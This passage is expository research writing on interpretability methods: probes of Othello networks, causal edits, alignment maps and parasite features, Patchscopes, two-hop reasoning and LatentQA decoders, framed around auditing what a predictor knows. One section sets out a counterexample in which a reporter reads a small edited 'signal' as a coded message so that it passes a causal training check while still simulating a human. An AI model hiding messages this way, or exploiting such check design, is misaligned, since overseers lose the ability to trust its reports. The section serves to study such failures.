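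Later experiments have mostly supported the claim that networks trained on Othello represent the board internally. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Probes trained on ordinary Othello could be used to edit the network's representation of the board in the other game nearly as well as that game's own probes. They also paired Othello with a copy in which the names of the squares were scrambled. The probe directions for the two games looked unrelated, but one rotation per layer brought them to a similarity of 0.98, compared with about 0.68 when the same method was applied to shuffled directions. The network had apparently learned the same kind of board representation for both sets of names.

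Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, wanted evidence that didn't depend on probes, partly because probes can pick up spurious correlations. They trained seven language models on Othello and measured how well one model's activations could be mapped onto another's. The match was often close, with 93.1% similarity between GPT-2 and BART, and they consider this stronger evidence than probe results.

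It looks weaker to me because the models in that comparison had learned from only 20,000 games and still chose illegal moves between 24% and 38% of the time on random legal games. They are very unlikely to have represented the board accurately, so part of the similarity probably comes from something else, such as the list of moves that both models had read. Models trained on the full set of random games all chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, but the rate was between 2.8% and 6.2% when they had to produce two moves in a row.

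A better probe can also add structure of its own. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) again reached 99% accuracy with linear probes, and their edits left almost no errors even when they changed several squares at once. They then built a probe that learns one set of numbers for each square and another for each state ("mine", "theirs" or empty), and combines them. This probe matches the linear probes' accuracy with about 57,000 weights instead of about 98,000.

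The numbers the probe learned for the squares reflected the layout of the board. Distances between rows and columns accounted for 54% of the variation in how similar two squares' numbers were. When Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards, the probe was still 99% accurate, and the distances still accounted for 24% of the variation. Some of the match with the board's layout therefore came from the probe's design and from which boards occur in play. Lee and colleagues don't claim that Othello-GPT itself keeps squares and colours separate.

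The most serious qualification is that Othello networks seem to rely only weakly on the board when they learn a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave every board a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned Othello networks on a small number of labelled games. If a network generalises from the board, it should give the same answer for any two lists of moves that lead to the same position. The networks showed only a weak tendency to do this. They generalised more from the set of legal next moves, so they tended to treat different boards as alike if the same moves were legal on both.

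This is consistent with the editing experiments, which tested the board's role in choosing legal moves, the task the network had learned. But it limits what an auditor could conclude from a correct reading, because a network may use its representation of the board to play and still make little use of it when it learns something new.

How well the model represents the board also depends on its training games. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, recount an earlier finding that the championship version may predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. It also produces mostly invalid games if someone replaces even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. This fits the probe results, since the best probe for that version misread 9.4% of squares. The version trained on random games is much more consistent, but Cao and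 colleagues found that late in the game it gives illegal moves a combined probability of up to 7.1%. The 0.01% figure doesn't capture this because it counts only the single most likely move.

Othello is also an unusually favourable case for finding a stored world model. Nanda estimates that the board takes up roughly 128 of the network's 512 numbers per move, which is worthwhile only because the network has nothing to predict except legal moves. Nanda expects language models to build something similar only when it helps them enough with predicting the next word, and otherwise to use shortcuts that take up less capacity. Tang and colleagues' study of boxes seems to provide an example, since its language models gathered a box's contents only once the text included a question about that box.

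## Flexible mappings that make random networks pass causal tests

A causal test, such as editing Othello-GPT's board, counts a probe's answer as the predictor's knowledge only if changing what the probe reads changes what the predictor does. This addresses the second condition on Christiano and colleagues' checklist, that the predictor must use a fact as well as represent it. But even a network with random weights can pass if the experimenter chooses a flexible enough method for changing the activations. The test therefore may not settle how powerful a probe can be, even though a probe that did all the inference itself would have nothing to change in the predictor.

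Researchers mainly either delete the information and see whether the predictor gets worse at its task, or replace it with information from another input and see whether the output changes to match.

### Deleting what a probe reads

A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The simplest deletion removes that direction:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, and *h* · *w* is the probe's weighted sum. After the deletion this sum is zero for every input, so the probe can't tell inputs apart. Researchers have often taken a large drop in the predictor's performance as evidence that it needed the information, and a small drop as evidence that it didn't.

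Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that neither conclusion follows, because the information is usually still in the activations. Suppose the activations contain the same fact twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, *y*), from which a new probe can read the fact perfectly. The network's performance collapses if it was using the deleted copy and doesn't change if it was using the other one, but the fact remains in the activations in both cases.

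Jiang trained small networks of five designs to track one of three things as they read a sequence: whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, the order of three objects after a series of rearrangements, or how deeply brackets were nested. In a transformer (the design behind most language models) trained on brackets, a probe was 100% accurate before a single direction was deleted, and so was a new probe trained afterwards. In a network trained on odd and even counts, probe accuracy went from 98.7% to 98.8%. Yet the deletion reduced task accuracy by close to a third on brackets and by at most 4.9% on the other two tasks. Someone relying on these reductions would have concluded that the networks for those two tasks hardly used what the probe read.

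Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, is more thorough. It deletes the probe's direction, then repeatedly trains a new probe on what is left and deletes that probe's direction, until no linear probe does better than chance. The researcher then runs the network without these directions. Deleting many directions damages the network regardless of what they contain, so Jiang also deleted equal numbers of random directions for comparison. The losses below are shares of each network's accuracy above chance, averaged over four training runs.

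| Network | Task | Directions deleted | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Odd or even | 96 | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Transformer | Rearrangements | 96 | 96.8% | 3.9% |
| Transformer | Brackets | 32 | 82.9% | 3.8% |
| Mamba | Odd or even | 72 | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| Pythia-160M, a pretrained language model | Odd or even | 256 | 71% | 2.4% |

The small networks for the odd-or-even and rearrangement tasks depended heavily on what the probes read. In nine of the ten combinations of design and task, deleting it caused a loss of between 78% and 98%, while random deletions caused a loss of at most 3.9%.

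The exception was Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, on odd and even counts. In one run, a new probe fell to 51.4%, close to chance, after 23 deletions, but the network still solved the task. It may have been using the information in a form that linear probes can't read, which this method doesn't remove. In many other runs, the deletions reached the limit of 100 directions out of 128 before the probes fell to chance, so the losses in those runs come from a partial deletion.

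Even completely deleting a probe's direction doesn't show whether the predictor or the probe made the inference. When a linear probe infers "the key is on the truck" by adding two facts that the predictor stores, deleting the probe's direction damages both facts. If the predictor uses either fact, its predictions get worse, even though it never combined them.

### Swapping a value between two inputs

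An interchange intervention replaces an intermediate value with the value it would have had on a different input. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small circuit that takes four digits, each 0 or 1. One part outputs 1 if the first two digits match, another does the same for the last two, and the final output is 1 if those two results are equal.

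| | Digits | First pair matches | Last pair matches | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source input | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Base input with the source's result for the first pair | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The output is 0 for each input alone, but 1 after the swap. Another circuit could get every answer right by adding all four digits at once and checking whether the total is even. It would compute no separate value for the first pair, so there would be nothing to swap. Interchange interventions can therefore distinguish between methods that always give the same answers.

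In a neural network, a value such as "the first pair matches" may be spread over many activations. Researchers therefore train an alignment map *φ*, a reversible function that turns the activations into a new list of numbers with the value in a known place. A swap then works as follows:

1. Run the network on both inputs and record the activations at one layer.
2. Apply *φ* to each list of activations.
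3. Copy the chosen numbers from the source's new list into the base's.
4. Apply the inverse, *φ*⁻¹, to turn the result back into activations.
5. Let the network finish its computation from there.

Training adjusts the map until the network's output after each swap matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps not used in training for which the two outputs match. Researchers have taken a high score as evidence that the network runs the algorithm.

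### When the map runs the algorithm

A map can construct a value as well as locate one. Geiger and colleagues also describe a circuit that takes a shortcut. It compares the first two digits to get *d*₁, computes the final answer *d*₂ directly from all four digits, and outputs *d*₂. No part of it compares the last two digits, and changing *d*₁ has no effect on the output. But a map can replace *d*₂ with a new value that is 1 when *d*₁ and *d*₂ match and 0 when they don't. This value always equals the missing comparison of the last two digits, so with this map the shortcut circuit passes every swap test for the circuit that compares both pairs.

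For the base input in the table, *d*₁ is 1 and *d*₂ is 0, so the new value is 0. Copying *d*₁ = 0 from the source leaves a pair of zeros. The new value of 0 means that *d*₁ and *d*₂ differ, so the map sets *d*₂ to 1 when it converts the pair back to the circuit's own values. The circuit outputs this 1, as the test requires, but the map computed it. A linear map couldn't do this, because checking whether two values match is the exclusive-or problem again. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each of the algorithm's values.

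Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that such maps exist for a very wide range of networks. Take any algorithm that gives the right answers on some task. Some alignment map makes a network pass every swap test for that algorithm if five conditions hold:

- The inputs are countable, which means one could put them in a numbered list, as one can with all finite texts.
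- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- From every layer, each possible output is reachable with some choice of activations.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each step of the algorithm a place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on the fact that the inputs and swaps produce only countably many of the uncountably many possible activation patterns. The map can therefore recode each pattern as a list of numbers, any one of which identifies the whole pattern. When a swap creates a list that mixes numbers from two inputs, the map can compute the algorithm's output from that list and then choose unused activations that make the network produce the same output. Because the map runs the algorithm, the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each output.

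Because of the fifth condition, the theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, but the experiments do. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm determines which of the two people is doing the giving, then names the other. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, using a reversible neural network as the map. Only the two larger models had learned the task, but models of every size reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% with random weights. The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, while an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly throughout training.

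Another experiment used networks trained to follow a known algorithm. The input was three pairs, and the right answer was "yes" if the middle pair and at least one other pair matched. The first algorithm starts by checking whether the first and middle pairs both match, and whether the middle and last pairs both match. The second starts by checking whether the middle pair matches by itself, and whether either outer pair matches. When a network was trained on the first algorithm, linear maps scored 100% for that algorithm and about 75% for the second. With flexible maps, the difference almost disappeared. Training a network on the second algorithm gave the same pattern, with linear maps scoring about 65% for the first algorithm and flexible maps scoring 100% for both.

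The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but training may not find it. Sutter and colleagues tried an algorithm that had to keep a copy of the first list, on a task like the four-digit circuit but with lists of numbers instead of digits. Flexible maps stayed near 50% accuracy. When the researchers cut the training data from 1.28 million swaps to 1,000, a map matched over 99% of those 1,000, so the maps had probably been too small for the full set.

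An alignment map is in effect a reporter that writes to the activations as well as reading them, so it raises the same problem of how much computation to allow. Sutter and colleagues compare this problem to the dispute over probes, which they say nobody settled. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores a value linearly, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. Their results suggest that weighing accuracy against complexity in this way can be informative. As the largest language model learned to complete the sentences, the maps it needed became simpler, until a single layer was enough. The scores of linear maps also followed the model's performance more closely than those of flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to see this as a sign of linear storage, but couldn't justify the inference formally.

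### New inputs and simpler maps

Philosophers had a version of this problem before neural networks made it practical. An early account held that a physical system runs a program if some mapping connects its states to the program's, a condition critics argued was too easy to satisfy. Geiger and colleagues, whose work appeared a month after the theorem, defend causal tests as a way to make the account stricter. They accept that loose rules about mappings could lead to too many claims about what a system represents, and argue that the choice of rules is best studied together with generalisation and prediction.

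An additional experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this emphasis on generalisation. Their main experiment tested the maps on new sentences that reused names from the training sentences. When the test sentences used entirely different names, even flexible maps failed on a language model with random weights. On the trained model, flexible maps still scored 100%, and linear maps did reasonably well. The perfect scores with random weights in the main experiment therefore probably depended on the reused names.

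Testing on new inputs is a good control against memorising, but a map can also learn a general rule. For example, the map for the shortcut circuit works on all sixteen possible inputs.

Restricting maps to linear ones would exclude that rule, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found that linear maps can also pass causal tests for the wrong reasons. A linear map may connect a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They call the result a parasite feature.

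They found one in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. A plausible algorithm adds the last digits, records whether there is a 1 to carry, and adjusts the tens. The sum 27 + 64 has a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. The usual linear maps, which only rotate the activations, couldn't produce this change, but slightly more general linear maps could.

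In a simplified version, let *c* be 1 if there is a carry and 0 otherwise, and let *t* be the position along a direction in which each unit adds ten to the answer. The map turns (*c*, *t*) into (*c*, *t* − *c*). If *t* is 0 for 27 + 64, the map gives (1, −1). Copying *c* from the other sum, which has no carry, changes this to (0, −1). That translates back to *t* = −1, so the answer falls by ten. The swap works even if the model never uses *c* to set *t*, because the map's subtraction connects them.

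When Sutter and colleagues deleted the two directions their map had found, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs left it at 99.1% on average. Other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a deletion, so the small drop doesn't prove that the model wasn't using those two directions. But the researchers could also make the carry change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no sensible method of addition would do. In another language model, they made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, as in "The woman next to the counter are".

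Makelov and colleagues had already shown a similar effect in 2024, when they found that an edit can work by activating a pathway that is dormant when the network runs normally. Wu and colleagues replied that using such a pathway doesn't by itself make an edit misleading. The steering direction for a parasite feature can be one that the model normally uses for something else, so the feature doesn't need a dormant pathway.

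One way to spot a parasite is to move inputs around in the map's two-dimensional space and record how the output changes. For genuine subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. The inputs for the parasite features lay in a region where moving them didn't change the output until they left it.

### Choosing a reporter by its edits

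Abram Demski's prize-winning entry to the Alignment Research Center's contest would use causal tests during training, to tell an honest reporter from a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center describes the procedure roughly as follows:

1. A person questions the reporter about a scenario and chooses a change, such as "What if the diamond had been stolen?"
2. The training procedure makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that gets the reporter to say that the diamond is gone.
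3. The predictor recomputes everything that depends on the changed part.
4. The reporter answers further questions about the new state, and the person judges whether the answers are plausible.

Suppose the person asks for a theft that the camera misses. A simple human simulator answers from the footage, so the procedure has to alter the footage to change its answer, and the person would notice. An honest translator's answer can change while the footage stays the same. The person doesn't need to understand how the theft worked, because they know they asked for one.

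The procedure works best if each of the reporter's answers depends on a fixed set of variables in the predictor. The Center doesn't think one can rely on this, for the same reason it rejected giving reporters a fixed list of activations. Its other counterexample is a reporter that monitors one part of the predictor's computation, which the Center calls the signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person watching the footage. If the signal has changed, the reporter treats the change as a coded message, such as "the diamond was stolen", and simulates a person who has been told this. Writing the message takes a much smaller change than altering an honest translator's answer, so the procedure would select it. The reporter's later answers would all be consistent with a theft.

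A later analysis considers adding random noise to destroy such messages. But the reporter could repeat a message in many places, and the noise might disturb an honest translator even more. Penalising an edit for each place it changes would discourage repetition, but an honest edit might also need many changes. The analysis also suggests having one reporter make the edit and another, which doesn't have the code, answer the questions.

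A coded message doesn't change the predictor's picture of the vault, so one could also check the footage. This would help if the person had asked for a theft in plain view, because the footage should then show it. But if the camera misses the theft, the footage should stay the same, so the predictor's output gives nothing to check in the cases where people most need an honest reporter.

### What a pass or a failure supports

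Passing a swap test shows that editing the chosen activations can control the predictor's output. How much more it shows depends largely on how those activations were chosen. In both sets of swap experiments, training rewarded the map for the same outputs that the test later scored, so the map could learn to steer the network directly. Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, trained their Othello probes only to read the board, with no training signal about which moves should follow. It is therefore hard to explain why edits along the probes' directions worked unless Othello-GPT uses those directions to represent the board.

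A map trained on the predictor's outputs needs to pass more tests. It should fail on a network with random weights and succeed on unfamiliar inputs, and deleting what it found should do more damage than random deletions. Even passing these tests might not show that the predictor stored a conclusion. A map for "the key is on the truck" could itself combine two simpler facts, that the key is in the box and that the box is on the truck, and then push the predictor towards the word "truck". Such a map would work on new keys and boxes too. A stronger test would change only the conclusion, in a direction found without training on the outputs, while both simpler facts remain readable. If a prediction that depends on the key's location then changed accordingly, the predictor had probably combined the facts itself.

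Failures are harder to interpret. If performance drops only slightly after one direction is deleted, that means little unless a newly trained probe also fails to find the fact. If a linear swap fails, the predictor may store the value nonlinearly or in different terms from those tested, as Othello-GPT did with "mine" and "theirs". When a thorough deletion doesn't reduce performance, as in Jiang's one Mamba run, the predictor doesn't need a linearly readable version of the fact at that layer for that task. It may still know the fact, and an auditor would need to test other layers, other tasks and nonlinear forms before concluding that it doesn't.

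## Two-hop questions that a second forward pass completes

A predictor can have both facts that a conclusion needs and still not reach it. To complete the sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for example, a language model has to work out that John Lennon performed the song, then recall that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question. Lennon is the bridge entity, because the answer depends on him although the sentence doesn't name him. Language models sometimes get such questions wrong even when they can answer each hop separately.

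In two experiments from 2024, researchers took activations from one run of a model and inserted them into a second run of the same model. The second run often answered correctly where an ordinary run had failed. This is probably the clearest real example of a reporter finishing a predictor's reasoning.

### Moving an activation into another prompt

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, introduced the general method, which uses a language model to put activations into words:

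1. Run the predictor on a source prompt, such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", and record the activations at one token and one layer.
2. Write a target prompt that encourages a description. It might list three names, each with a short description, and end with the placeholder "x".
3. Run a language model on the target prompt, and at a chosen layer replace the placeholder's activations with the recorded ones.
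4. Let the model finish its computation, and read the text it generates.

The reporter is now a whole language model, and it needs no training. When Vicuna 13B read its own activations for Diana's name, activations from the first two layers produced "Country in the United Kingdom", which describes Wales. Activations from layer 5 produced a description of the title held by the Prince of Wales's wife. At layer 6, the output included Diana's name, the years of her birth and death, and a mention of her humanitarian work.

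The sequence suggests that the model was gradually combining the words of the name. But the dates needn't have been in the activations, because a run that receives enough information to identify Diana can produce them from its weights. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the swap can add information. But the second run doesn't receive the source prompt, so anything specific to that prompt has to come through the inserted activations.

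In another test, the second run had to recall a fact about whatever the activations identified. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took activations for "United States" from ordinary sentences and inserted them at the end of "The largest city in x". On such questions, the language model GPT-J named a company's chief executive 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for a linear probe. It did significantly better than the probe on six of twelve kinds of fact. Part of the gap probably arose because the probe had little training data, with fewer than 40 examples for six of the twelve kinds of fact. An answer also counted as correct if it appeared with any choice of target layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that a correct answer shows the model can get to the fact from the activations, not that the activations explicitly encode it.

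### Correcting a two-hop answer

Ghandeharioun and colleagues then used the method to repair two-hop answers. They generated 1,104 questions and kept the 46 for which Vicuna 13B could answer both hops separately. Of these, 33 were about the country a food comes from. Another was "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script".

One run processed only "the company that created Visual Basic Script", and by the last word it should have worked out that this was Microsoft. The other processed only "The current CEO of", with the first run's final activations in place of those at "of". Answering normally, Vicuna got 19.57% of the questions right, or 9 of 46. With the instruction "Let's think step by step", it got 35.71%, and with the inserted activations 50%, or 23 of 46. (No whole number out of 46 gives 35.71%, so that figure presumably comes from a slightly different set.)

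The comparison favours the inserted activations. A question counted as correct if any combination of source and target layer worked, and Vicuna 13B's 40 layers allow up to 1,600 attempts. The step-by-step condition had one attempt, with only 20 tokens for both reasoning and answer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also knew where each question divided into its two hops. They present the result as a proof of concept, not a rival to written reasoning.

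The input to the run that identified Microsoft did not include the words "The current CEO of", so nothing in it singled out the chief executive from everything else the model might recall about the company. The second run's input did not include "Visual Basic". It seems fairly clear, then, that the researchers divided the question and the second run made the second hop.

### Hopping too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied why models fail when they see the whole question. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six models with 6.9 billion to 70 billion weights. For each model, they removed questions that it could answer without reasoning, for instance if it completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". They then collected questions that the model got wrong even though it answered each hop correctly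 on its own.

Patchscopes detected the bridge entity at the end of the first hop in 41% to 78% of these failures, depending on the model. The models had often identified Lennon but failed to reach Ono. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the final answer was right and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong.

This suggested that the model may identify Lennon too late to recall his spouse. A transformer's layers have different weights, and the layers that can recall the spouse may come before the point at which the model identifies Lennon. To test this, Biran and colleagues recorded an activation at a later layer, reran the same question, and inserted the activation at the same token in an earlier layer. This method, which they call back-patching, lets the model's earlier layers process the later activation without changing the model's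 weights.

| Model | Failed questions | Recovered by back-patching at the end of the first hop | Recovered by back-patching at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 351 | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 413 | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 371 | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 595 | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66.3% | 56.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 63.2% | 61.8% |

A question counted as recovered if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs. If each pair independently had a 0.1% chance (an invented figure) of producing the right name by luck, at least one pair would succeed on about 39% of questions, roughly the first result for LLaMA 3 8B. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar outputs, so the attempts aren't independent and luck probably explains much less than this. But someone has to know the right answer to pick the pair that works,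 and Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions.

Experiments that insert new facts into a model's weights give better support for the timing explanation. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) found that a new fact worked best in an early layer when it was needed for a question's first hop, and in a late layer when it was needed for the second. Copying the fact into several layers raised two-hop accuracy by 15.5 percentage points, nearly doubling it. The model then answered in one ordinary forward pass, and nobody had to look at the answer to choose layers.

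### What the second run shows about the predictor

When back-patching recovers an answer, the simplest explanation is that the first run had Lennon in its activations and the fact about his marriage in its weights but never combined them. If so, "Yoko Ono" is a derived conclusion, and the predictor didn't know the answer on that input by the standard of Christiano and colleagues, because no feature of its computation tracked the answer and improved its prediction.

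This is less certain because Biran and colleagues also found that, in 33% to 65% of the failures, Patchscopes produced the correct final answer from the activations at the end of the question. Perhaps the model had computed "Yoko Ono" but then gave a different answer a higher probability. Or the activations may have encoded both "John Lennon" and "spouse", and the second run combined them. The target prompt was only a request to describe "x", so it didn't supply the relation, but the last token of the question could have. Patchscopes can't distinguish these possibilities, because the second run has enough layers left to make the inference itself.

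Since both runs use the same weights, the reporter has no store of facts that the predictor lacks. The predictor already knew about the marriage dispositionally, in Chalmers's sense. The result shows that the predictor was one more pass away from the answer, which is close to Demski's idea of what a computationally close version of a predictor could report. An auditor can't use the reporter's conclusion to explain the wrong answer the model has just given, but that conclusion could easily affect what the model does next. Once a model writes "John Lennon", the name enters the next forward pass at the first layer, and the second hop becomes an ordinary one-hop question.

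None of this holds if the reporter has different weights. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used Vicuna 13B to read activations from the smaller Vicuna 7B. Activations from one model don't generally mean the same thing in another, so moving them across requires a learned conversion, such as

*h*′ = *Ah* + *b*

where *h* is the smaller model's list of activations, and training sets the matrix *A* and the list *b*. The larger Vicuna's descriptions were generally closer to Wikipedia's than those the smaller model gave of its own activations. With the Pythia models, the larger one was worse at describing names even from its own activations, and using it as the reader helped less.

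A closer match to Wikipedia doesn't show that the smaller model knew more than it could express. Suppose its activations identify Microsoft, and the larger model reading them adds that Satya Nadella runs the company. The smaller model might never have learned this, or might have learned from old text that Steve Ballmer does. The larger model's correct answer would then hide the smaller model's ignorance or mistake. Asking the smaller model directly who runs Microsoft would reveal the problem here, but this only works for facts a model is willing and able to state. Later experiments on readers that answer from their own knowledge found the same problem on a larger scale.

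### Both hops in one pass

Some models now make both hops themselves. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They approximated the model with a more interpretable one, found features in it for Texas, and suppressed these in the original while activating features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that it had worked out the state and used it to find the capital, although it also used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. They chose this example because their method worked on it, and report that the method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

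How often models do this depends heavily on the facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* excluded questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training. The best models combined the facts in 80% of cases when the bridge was a country and 5% when it was a year. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models such as GPT-4o couldn't combine two invented facts learned through fine-tuning, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the ability only began to appear in models with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text. Even those models lost most of their advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of background text came before the question.

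Larger commercial models do much better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models, without written reasoning, on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three-hop questions, Gemini 3 Pro got 34%. Meaningless filler after the question, the numbers from 1 to 300, raised the two newer models' scores. Without it, Gemini's two-hop score was 46%.

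In September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reported a further jump for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra over its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Several of the questions ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and each version of the question describes that capital less directly than the one before.

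| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of these answers. The post's tentative explanation is that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers more than once. A fact stored in an early layer would then be available again after the model had found the bridge entity. OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence rather than looping.

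Looping in effect makes the model do its own back-patching, and small experiments suggest why it could help. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts. It failed on two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in training only by itself. The lower layers had already found the answer for such facts, so the upper layers had learned only to pass it to the output and couldn't look up the second fact from a bridge entity. When the top four layers shared weights with the bottom four, the model could also answer these questions.

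Looping doesn't always work, though. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models to predict every token, as ordinary language models do, and tested them on two-hop questions whose bridge entities had appeared in no two-hop training example. Both a standard transformer and a looped one answered almost none of these questions. A design that passed the bridge entity to the second loop as an input word did better for a while, but got worse with further training.

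In a looped predictor, the second pass is part of the predictor's own computation, so a conclusion it reaches there counts as stored. If a reporter took the activations after the first loop and ran them through the same layers again, it would reproduce an inference that the predictor was about to make. An auditor therefore needs to know how much computation the predictor does before it acts. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) offers a way to set an upper limit on this, by measuring the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable step such as written reasoning. The measure gives a maximum length for a hidden chain of inference, but it doesn't show which inferences a model actually makes.

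Researchers who use Patchscopes to find the layer at which a model makes those inferences have to allow for inference by the second forward pass. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to questions that Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1, as expected. On four-hop questions the order reversed, with the final answer at layer 4.2 and the first bridge entity at 5.6. Liu and colleagues conclude that models recall many likely answers early and select among them later, instead of taking one hop at a time. They may be right, but a second pass that receives activations from layer 4 can have nearly all of its own layers left in which to infer the answer. Liu and colleagues filtered out noisy descriptions and the reversal remained, but that filter wouldn't remove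 a correct answer that the second pass had worked out itself.

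## PersonaQA and language models that answer from their own knowledge

When the larger Vicuna model described the smaller one's activations, its descriptions could include facts that only the larger model knew. The same problem affects decoder models, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers can measure it by inventing people, teaching facts about them to only one of the two models, and checking whether those facts appear in the answers.

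### How LatentQA trains a decoder

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, defined a task of the same name, which is to answer open-ended questions about a model's activations in ordinary language. Instead of using an untrained reader as Patchscopes does, Pan and colleagues trained one, with a method called Latent Interpretation Tuning:

1. Write a control prompt that gives the predictor some property, such as talking like a pirate, and add an ordinary user message.
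2. Have a separate language model write questions and answers about that property. One question might be how the assistant will express itself.
3. Run the predictor on the prompt and record its activations at layer 15.
4. Insert these into the first layer of a second copy of the same model, followed by one of the questions.
5. Adjust the copy's weights so that the written answer becomes more likely.

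The loss is

*L* = −log *p*(*a* | *h*, *q*)

where *p* is the probability that the decoder gives the written answer *a* after receiving the activations *h* and the question *q*. The dataset had 16,732 examples.

A decoder could lower this loss by recovering the words "talk like a pirate" from the activations and repeating them. To discourage this, Pan and colleagues sometimes withheld the control prompt's activations and supplied only those from the user message. The user message comes after the control prompt, so its activations can still reflect the instruction.

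The loss doesn't discourage the decoder from using its own knowledge, though. It resembles the Alignment Research Center's formula without the penalty on the reporter. The activations also enter at the decoder's first layer, so the decoder can use all of its layers for further inference.

Pan and colleagues also used the decoder to steer the predictor. They chose an answer for the decoder to give, then trained the predictor until the decoder gave it, for instance to change the sentiment of the predictor's writing. This shows that the decoder's answers depend on activations that affect the predictor's behaviour, but as with the edits to Othello-GPT, the decoder may still be inferring the answers from simpler facts.

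### Answering from the text alone

Pan and colleagues also tested their decoder on facts about things a text mentions, such as a country's currency. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Millicent Li and colleagues repeated this test with an additional control, an ordinary copy of the model that received the predictor's input text and the question but no activations. The predictor, the decoder and the control were all versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and an answer counted as correct if the right name appeared in its first 20 tokens.

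| Fact | Examples | Trained decoder | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 128 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 36 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Position an athlete plays | 1,344 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
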